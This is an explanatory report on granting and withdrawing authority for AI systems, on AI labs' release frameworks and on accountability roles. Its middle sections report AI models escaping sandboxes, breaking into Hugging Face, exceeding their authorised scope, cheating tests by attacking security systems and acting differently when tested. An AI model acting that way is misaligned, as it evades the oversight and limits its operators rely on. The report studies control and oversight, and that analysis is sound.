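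### How much does a clean record prove?

Bara specifies a number of cycles but no number of cases, and the strength of the evidence depends on the cases. Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate at which this chance is still 5% is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: after *n* clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Li and Zhao's limit on undiscovered facts has the same form.

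| Clean cycles | Bound with 50 cases per cycle | Bound with 500 cases per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 0.75% | 0.075% |

Eight clean cycles of 50 refunds each are compatible with a failure rate of 0.75%, or 75 wrong decisions per 10,000 requests. Bounding the rate at 0.1% requires 3,000 clean cases. Collecting them would take more than two years at 50 per two-week cycle, but six weeks with the refund desk's weekly sample of 500 payments. Similarly, if the coding team's quarter without an incident covered 40 updates, the failure rate could still be about 7%. A contract should therefore state the number of checked cases required.

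Few systems will have a perfect record. With one error the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two about 6.3/*n*, so one error in 400 cases gives a bound of about 1.2%. Requiring zero errors would hold back good systems, since a model with a 0.5% error rate completes 400 cases without an error only 13% of the time. Bara sensibly distinguishes ordinary errors, which must stay below a limit, from critical errors, which rule out promotion altogether.

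The rule also assumes that cases are independent. If a single fault, such as a broken delivery feed, would spoil all 50 refunds in a cycle, then eight clean cycles are closer to eight cases than to 400. With eight cases, the exact bound is 31%.

Rare, costly errors are the hardest to detect by counting. Suppose that with a higher limit, the model makes a €20 mistake in one request in 200 and falls for a €2,000 fraud in one request in 5,000. The small mistakes then cost an average of 10 cents per request, and the frauds cost 40. A sample of 400 requests will contain two small mistakes on average but has a 92% chance of containing no fraud, so the retailer would probably miss the more expensive problem. Even 15,000 requests without a fraud would only bound the fraud rate at 0.02%, the rate assumed here.

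The retailer can look for such errors directly by building test requests around known frauds, and it can limit the loss from any errors it misses. Both approaches are more useful than waiting for a fraud that occurs once in 5,000 requests to turn up in a sample, though neither gives a precise failure rate.

### Why the record can look too good

The refund model's record covers only the cases it was allowed to decide. Requests above €100 and requests with low confidence went to clerks, so thousands of correct small payments are little evidence of how well the model would handle either kind. Malik's 90% figure is similarly limited because it covers well-understood failures, while engineers handle the unusual ones.

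The retailer has some evidence relevant to the proposed €500 limit. The model already estimates the probability that a refund is due before it passes a larger request to a clerk, so staff can compare its estimates with the clerks' decisions. But the clerks see the model's estimate, which may influence them. Hiding it on a random sample of requests would make the comparison fairer.

Past corrections can also make a system look better than it is. While clerks approve each payment, the number of customer complaints reflects the combined work of the model and the clerks. Removing the clerks also removes the corrections that kept complaints low. The retailer should judge the model by what it proposed before anyone changed it.

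In Weber and Taneja's design, the system also stores corrections and retrieves relevant ones to guide later outputs, so an agent may do well on a case because a person recently corrected one like it. Once the agent acts alone, it will receive fewer corrections, and the stored ones may become outdated. A fairer test would include new kinds of cases and check that performance does not drop when there are fewer corrections.

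Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped looking carefully. If clerks change 2% of the model's proposals but catch 30 of 50 errors that a supervisor planted, they are probably catching about 60% of real errors, and the model's error rate is nearer 3.3%. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

### Losing authority

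Bara makes promotion slow and demotion fast. A system loses its tier immediately after a critical error, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. This makes sense because demoting a sound model wastes only clerks' time, while a faulty model left in place pays out money that may never be recovered. Promotion also needs more evidence, because one disastrous payment proves that the model can make them, but it takes thousands of good payments to show that they are rare.

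The desk should be slower to demote a model for ordinary errors. Suppose it does so whenever the weekly sample of 500 payments contains six or more mistakes, which is more than the 1% allowed. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach six in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. Bara's rule for ordinary errors requires two bad cycles in a row, which cuts the chance of a false alarm in any given two weeks to about 0.2%. But it also means that a model whose error rate has risen to 2% keeps making payments for at least another week. The retailer could compromise by lowering the payment limit after the first bad week and removing the authority to pay after the second.

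If demotion and return use the same threshold, a system near it will keep losing and regaining authority. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% would have six or more mistakes in about 38% of weeks. Each switch would move thousands of requests to or from the clerks, making the clerks' shifts hard to plan.

Shajari suggests a cool-down period, or a stricter standard for regaining authority than for keeping it. Before restoring a demoted model's authority, the desk could require at least four weeks to pass, with no more than 10 mistakes in 2,000 payments that the model would have made. A model with a 1% error rate would pass this test about 1% of the time, and one with a 0.3% rate about 96% of the time. Shajari adds that the agent must not control the record of its demotions.

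Weber and Taneja require a demoted agent to pass the full promotion test again and get new human authorisation. Shajari's trading agent regained its authority when familiar market conditions returned. The refund desk could use both approaches. After a postal strike, the model could regain its authority once delivery records were reliable, because its earlier results would apply again. If the model itself made a serious mistake, it should have to requalify.

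The desk needs to know why corrections rose before it fixes anything. Weber and Taneja distinguish between a decline in the agent's performance, a change in the professional's methods, and a change in the scoring criteria. If management has just shortened the returns period, clerks may be correcting a model that still applies the old rule correctly. The desk should stop the affected payments in each case, but it shouldn't retrain the model if supplying the new policy would be enough.

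Demotion also has to apply to actions already under way. If the model has put 300 payments in a queue when a supervisor withdraws its authority, the payment program may still treat them as approved. Shajari gives each version of an agent's authority a number and attaches that number to every approval. The number changes when the authority changes, and the program rejects any action with an old number. In a simulated test, this stopped an outdated order before it reached the broker. The method can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted.

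One of Bara's triggers demotes a system immediately when too few people are available to check its work, but the lower tier requires more checking. This would cause trouble at a refund desk because, while a software team can postpone work until it has enough reviewers, refund requests keep arriving, and 23 clerks could not handle all 10,000 of them. The desk would have to narrow the model's authority in stages, for instance by keeping small refunds on regular orders automatic while clerks take the rest. Malik's "circuit breakers" similarly demote an agent for one category of incident, and return the whole system to an advisory role only if failures rise across all categories.

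Clerks who take the work back must still be able to do it. Bara proposes regular cycles in which people do the task without AI, from the second tier upwards. In Bara's scenario, a developer admits they haven't written a unit test from scratch in three months, and the team schedules one of these cycles.

### After a change

The results for version 6 remain true after the vendor installs version 7, but they describe a different system. Shajari distinguishes between valid and applicable evidence. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable if the present system and conditions match those it covers. A change in the system or conditions can therefore make valid evidence inapplicable, even if nobody made a mistake.

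A new prompt, tool or data source can have the same effect as a new model. Díaz and colleagues point out that developers now train leading models together with particular surrounding software, so the agent's behaviour depends partly on that software. At the refund desk, a new prompt might lead the model to read "I never got it" as proof of non-delivery. A new tool might let it issue vouchers, which no earlier test covered. In a new delivery feed, a blank field might mean "not yet scanned", when in the old one it meant "lost".

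Not every change matters. In one of Shajari's tests, changing the colour theme of a dashboard left the agent's authority alone, as it should have. For changes that do matter, Shajari describes three responses, which an organisation can combine:

- Reduce the agent's authority until it has new evidence. Clause 11 of the refund contract does this when the vendor changes the model.
- Keep only the authority whose evidence still applies. After a change of delivery feed, the model could still refund orders that the shop cancelled before dispatch.
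- Keep the existing authority if the original evidence explicitly covered this type of change.

The second and third options require somebody to have recorded what each piece of evidence depends on, and the organisation to notice the change. Shajari acknowledges that an agent keeps its old authority until a relevant change has been detected and processed. If a vendor alters its model without notice, version 7 could therefore operate on version 6's record. The retailer can require notice in its vendor contract and run a fixed set of test requests every day to detect unannounced changes.

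Frequent updates make it hard to base promotions on a system's record. Bara's last promotion takes eight two-week cycles, or 16 weeks. If the vendor updates the model every month and each update resets the count, the system can never reach the top tier. If updates never reset the count, the system may reach the top tier on the record of a model that no longer exists. The retailer could ask the vendor to keep one version available for longer, or it could carry authority over to a new version that passes a direct comparison with the old one. The comparison should include rare and costly cases, since two versions can perform equally well on ordinary refunds but differ on fraud.

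Malik's level 4 is harder to reconcile with this principle, because the agent can change its own procedures. Each revision may alter behaviour that engineers have already tested. Shajari would keep a revised agent away from consequential actions until somebody has established what authority it should have. That probably slows self-improvement, but without it an agent could earn trust with one procedure and then use another.

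### The case against ladders

One objection to a ladder of authority is that systems tend to gradually move up it. Bara expects organisations under pressure to delegate more and more, and notes that the better a system performs, the harder it is to justify the cost of checking it. Savings show up in this month's budget, but nobody sees the accidents that checks prevent. Once the retailer has cut clerks, demoting the system also becomes expensive, even if the rules allow anyone to trigger a demotion.

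Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unfit system will be promoted by luck, as they do in admission tests. An unfit system with a 10% chance of passing each promotion test has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten, so the organisation should count failed attempts and raise the standard for later ones.

The best defence against creep is probably a ceiling that performance alone cannot raise, such as Bara's limits for severe consequences or Shajari's separately declared maximum. A manager can raise the ceiling only by explicitly deciding to. An expiry date like the one in clause 11 also helps.

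A second objection is that success in one setting may be weak evidence of success in another. Shajari notes that good results in simulated trading do not show how an agent will cope with scarce buyers, partly completed orders or its own effect on prices. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. At the refund desk, promotion could change the requests the system receives. Professional fraudsters may ignore a system that pays at most €100 and target one that pays €500, so a spotless record at the lower limit would come from a period when few of them were trying to cheat it.

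Supporters of ladders can reply that this is a reason for small steps. The retailer could raise the limit to €150 first, cap the total paid under the new rule and have clerks check every such payment. If the first 300 are right, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% for the conditions in which the model made them. The objection still stands, because fraudsters may take longer than 300 payments to notice the change, but these measures limit how much the retailer can lose while it finds out.

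Instead of using a ladder, the retailer could permanently fix the model's authority according to how much harm an error could do. This is reasonable for irreversible decisions, but for routine refunds it would keep clerks busy with payments that the model may handle better. It also would not stop engineers from informally removing approval steps. A ladder at least requires somebody to state what evidence justified a change in authority. However, none of these works compares an organisation that uses a ladder with one that does not, so they do not show that ladders help.

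## How do AI laboratories decide whether to use or release their own models?

Before a retailer can buy access to a model, the laboratory that made it must decide to keep training it, then to let its own staff use it, and finally to sell access to it. The laboratory makes each decision separately because the model can do different kinds of harm at each stage. During training, the model might escape its closed test environment, or "sandbox". During internal use, it may read the laboratory's code and messages. After release, strangers may try to misuse it.

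OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the same three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Later it relies more on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI's staff can give a model used internally access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. Delaying a model's release therefore does not prevent harm from copies already in use inside the company.

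### OpenAI's route from test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means a model creates a new kind of threat. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help with making a known threat, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

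| Permission | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Security controls | Stop until OpenAI has specified an adequate standard of protection |
| Internal use | For cybersecurity, safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use | Safeguards required whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Public release | For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse | No release without sufficient safeguards |

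OpenAI's staff first run automated tests on the model. For each test, they set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do, and they treat the result as a lower bound on its abilities. They then send a "Capabilities Report" to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which uses the scores and its own judgement to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. A second report lists how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The committee can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

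The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without them. A safety committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. Employees can report suspected breaches and ask for a summary of the test results. But nobody independent of the chief executive has to agree before a release. By the "effective challenge" standard in the US bank guidance, the advisory group probably has the expertise and standing but is weak on independence.

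OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. Its top tier for cybersecurity repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. The Frontier Governance Framework allows OpenAI to keep developing, using and releasing a model in that tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires development to stop until OpenAI has specified a standard of protection. The stricter rule is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it without legislators' approval.

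### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Since February the policy has relied on a roadmap with detailed safety goals and on Risk Reports that estimate the combined risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

Under the version in force until February, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decisions and informed the board. Anthropic's (2026) changelog shows that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has since gained influence. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. This prevents management from simply picking lenient reviewers, though approving reviewers gives the Trust much less power than a veto over a release would.

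Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold. The policy then required a special safety argument for any model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all of an entry-level AI researcher's work. Anthropic, which had published this criterion in March 2025, concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, having promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That seems sensible when the test is unreliable, since publishing the report no longer depends on deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

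The current policy defines the threshold for AI research differently, and the new wording also had to be revised. Version 3.0 referred to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, which is harder to reach.

Google DeepMind (2025) organises its framework around Critical Capability Levels, which identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added an earlier warning stage. The newsletter frontierrisk explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that a Tracked Capability Level triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches the critical level. According to a third-party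 summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a designated governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can broadly deploy a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first under OpenAI's framework.

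A model qualifies as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had published this capability criterion 16 months earlier, in April 2025.

The evidence came from tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate exercise, gained full control of a hardened operating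 system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

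After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. For future versions of Astra, it held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

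OpenAI applied these requirements, which it could argue were the missing standard, before publishing a revised framework, and no revised version appears to have followed by December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the standard in advance or fitted it to Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. A retailer whose agent uses the API would need a handover rule for refunds that its vendor's monitor interrupts.

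In one test OpenAI relied on, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. If the zero came from 100 tests, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of up to 3%.

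Nobody outside OpenAI knows what results would have blocked the release. The framework requires staff to set a pass mark for each safeguard but does not include any. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the framework is a weak commitment because it specifies no level of assurance. The Astra decision supports this objection, since a reader can learn that the refusal rate was 91.5% but not whether 80% would have been enough.

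### Models that OpenAI held back

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI has since said it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This decision was based on how the model tends to behave, whereas the High and Critical thresholds are based on a model's capabilities. The criterion was partly public. On 1 September, OpenAI had named respect for authorised scope as a focus of its alignment work, and the 2025 framework lists reliable instruction-following among the claims that can support a release. But OpenAI had published no limit on how often a model may exceed its scope.

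*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concerns a model built for long tasks. OpenAI withdrew internal access to it in July and later restored access under monitoring. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats long-range autonomy as a research subject and leaves the conditions for internal use to be set later. The legal framework has tiers for loss of control, based partly on autonomy and deception, but OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory. OpenAI may well have made the right decision, but there was no settled public threshold to check it against.

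According to IT之家, a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause was a response to the containment failure and was unrelated to whether the model was ready for customers.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

The sharpest dispute about these frameworks came after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

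Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and because it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers that appropriate. Any company can do that, however, and the clarification does not answer the critics, who complain that Anthropic replaced a duty to pause with an option.

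The argument for the change is that a laboratory that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead and leave the world no safer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

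Such clauses rely on a company's judgement of its rivals, in which it has a commercial interest. If each laboratory holds back only when the others do, all of them may carry on even though each would have preferred a common pause. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI complains that it paused training, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Still, competition has not ruled out restraint altogether, since Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it says are unrelated to any security incident.

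In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one domain had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval to six months, reasoning that rushing lowers the quality of tests.

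That explanation is reasonable, and outsiders might never have learned of the lapses if Anthropic had not published them. But the same company set the deadline, missed it, judged the breach harmless and then doubled the time allowed, which a retailer would not accept from the vendor of its refund model.

AI companies normally reserve the right to revise their rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, found provisions on updates in 12 companies' policies, but conditions for halting development in only eight. The rules need revising because nobody can write a good test for a capability that does not yet exist. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, and OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its legal framework within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see what changed. As a further protection,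 companies could hold each model to the criteria in force when its testing began, unless the new ones are stricter.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's main proposal for the first of the three permissions is a safety case for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a laboratory should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each more capable generation of models may behave in ways that engineers of aircraft or nuclear plants do not have to expect.

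By November it had put part of this into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room. Every research job that uses agents to generate output must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identification number, and the system checks whether the job may continue each time it requests output from a model. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room itself fails, all requests are rejected.

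This is the most concrete change since October, because a researcher can no longer start such a job before someone has approved a safety case. But the software can check only for the approval, so a weak safety case passes once it is approved. The value of the check depends on who reviews the safety cases and whether they ever reject one.

### Outside evaluators, auditors and the law

In September Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, describes the terms in a critical review, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

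- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether any model has tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of the monitoring systems depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
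- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can receive source code, training data, unfinished models and access to researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more access than outsiders normally get, and it could reveal failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.

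Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more.

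OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI defends its terms as a balance between access, security and independence in a field that has no standard practice yet. The agreements are a first phase, and the evaluators' reports will be better evidence than the terms of whether the balance works.

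OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google and three other companies. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors usually check whether a company follows its own controls, and Mowshowitz finds that the four agreements lack this check. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, so the auditor would be the larger change for OpenAI.

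Illinois has made audits a legal requirement with SB 315. This has a clear advantage over the accord because a company cannot drop a legal duty by revising its policy. But if an audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. For the audit to restrain the company, the auditor also has to assess whether the framework is adequate.

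OpenAI's latest proposal, reported by InfoCom on 1 December, would replace each company's own thresholds with common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want each company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. At the first limit, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

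OpenAI would base these decisions partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores as a first step, but it calculated them with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

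## Who is made responsible, and by what rule?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model and appoints the committee that advises on that decision. The retailer's contract names the head of refunds as owner, and power would be similarly concentrated if that person also approved each new version and measured its errors. The head of refunds would then be deciding whether the desk still needs clerks, and their budget would improve if clerks left.

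To avoid this, a contract can give four roles to different people:

- The system owner answers for the system's use and results.
- The approver decides whether the system may start work or gain authority.
- The reviewer decides the cases that the system passes on at a switch point.
- The independent checker finds out whether the system and the other three people are doing what the contract requires.

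### A matrix for the refund desk

Project managers often set out roles in a RACI matrix, named after the words "responsible", "accountable", "consulted" and "informed". The responsible person (R) does the task, and the accountable person (A) answers for it. People consulted (C) give advice beforehand, and people informed (I) hear about it afterwards. A hypothetical matrix for the refund desk might look like this:

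| Task | Head of refunds (owner) | Operations director (approver) | Clerks and shift supervisors (reviewers) | Risk analyst (checker) | Machine learning team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a model or widen its authority | R | A | C | C | C |
| Edit the model's instructions within its existing authority | A | I | I | C | R |
| Pay refunds automatically | A | – | – | – | R |
| Decide requests that the model passes on | A | – | R | – | – |
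| Set the number of clerks | R | A | C | I | – |
| Stop the model's payments | A | I | R | I | I |
| Restart them | R | A | C | C | C |
| Recheck the weekly sample | I | I | R | A | – |

Each row of the table has exactly one accountable party (A). The machine learning team is responsible (R) for automatic payments because it maintains the model, which can't itself be held responsible. Any shift supervisor can stop the payments, but only the operations director can authorise a restart, because stopping should be easier than restarting, just as demotion should be easier than promotion. The risk analyst draws the weekly sample, clerks recheck it, and the analyst reports the result, so the head of refunds can't leave out awkward cases.

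The head of refunds is also accountable for the clerks' decisions. Clerks do 1,200 reviews a day with an error rate of 4%, so they make about 48 mistakes a day. The retailer used that 4% to calculate the model's threshold, so it has already accepted these mistakes and can't reasonably treat each one as misconduct. A clerk should still have to answer for skipping a required step, such as opening the delivery record before paying.

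A small shop may not have four people to spare. The owner can also review cases, but someone else should approve the system and check the results. If only one other person is available, they will be checking a system they approved. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than having the owner do everything. The "effective challenge" test from the US bank guidance can help the shop choose that person.

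### Two published schemes

*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) includes a matrix that assigns responsibility and accountability for a bank's short-term loans. HADA is a software design in which each role, from the chief credit officer to the customer, has an AI agent for questioning or changing the lending model. For an individual loan, the software is "responsible" and the business manager is accountable. This is workable because a person still answers for the result. But the software is both responsible and accountable for creating work assignments. If it loses the task of investigating a customer's complaint, the matrix names no person who has to explain why.

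The demonstration exposes a more serious weakness in the approval row. The bank changes its goal from winning customers to reducing credit losses. A data scientist finds that adding applicants' ZIP codes to the model reduces losses, but ZIP codes are closely related to income. Nobody objects, and the new version goes live. Under the matrix, the business manager approves the deployment, while the audit manager and the ethics manager only hear about it. The ethics manager removes the ZIP codes after a customer complains.

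A separate table of roles in the same paper lets the ethics manager reject changes to the data fields, which could have prevented the problem. It also gives the chief credit officer final sign-off on deployments, whereas the matrix only keeps that officer informed, so a bank that adopted both would have conflicting rules on who approves a model.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta present the matrix as one illustration. They tested the design by walking through five scripted scenarios with a model built on 614 public loan applications, and banking specialists reviewed the roles in three workshops. The scenarios show that the software can route a complaint to the right person, but not that a bank with this matrix would make fewer mistakes or explain them better.

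*Role-Level Accountability Contract*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes holding everyone involved with an AI system accountable for the outcome of their own role. An organisation can put these duties into signed contracts with its employees. CSIRO expects this to keep developers mindful of ethics, but warns that the contracts can be complex and that staff may feel confined to their prescribed tasks.

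A larger problem is that the result can be bad even when everyone meets their contract. At the refund desk, the warehouse team may deliver its records on time, the machine learning team may set the right threshold for 8-minute reviews, and the clerks may finish each review in the 5.25 minutes they now have, but the hurried clerks make more mistakes. The desk needs an owner who is accountable for the combined result, and role-level contracts can only supplement that owner.

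There is also no sign that organisations use these contracts internally. The four "known uses" that CSIRO lists are all agreements with outsiders: a government template for sharing data, one company's terms of service, a licence for users of a medical app and an agreement for evaluating software.

### Four official rules

Laws and official guidance give responsibility to different people. *From Principles To Practice* (2026), a survey of financial regulation by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, finds that regulators share priorities such as accountability and human oversight but pursue them through different legal structures. Two of the four rules below apply only to finance.

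| Rule | Who is responsible | Legal force | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A named official for each system | Binding on most federal departments | Since 2019, amended in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Companies, which must assign capable people to oversight | Law | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Singapore's guidelines | The board and senior management | Supervisory expectations | From October 2027 and October 2028 |
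| UK Senior Managers Regime | Individual senior managers | Law | Since 2016 |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions about a person's rights, privileges or interests. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for each system unless the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, names somebody else. That official must assess the system's impact, have it tested, train staff and tell people how to challenge a decision. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment form records the responsible assistant deputy minister's name.

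The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels. These were the requirements in the 2023 text, which the government has since amended:

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may | Nobody |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may | Nobody |
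| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This scheme ties the approver's seniority to the harm a decision could do, so a department can't let a junior manager approve a system just because its budget is small. Its weakness is that the system's owner completes the assessment that determines whether anyone more senior has to approve it. An official in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe effects as "moderate" instead of "high". Publishing the assessment and having outside experts review it make understating the effects riskier. Review requires at least one expert at Level II and at least two at Level IV, but Level I requires no review, so an assessment that badly understates the effects could avoid it.

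The Canadian government amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its earlier *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that the deputy head could transfer the role only to another "senior official", and that outside experts would review the impact assessment as well as the system. Departments would also have to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems.

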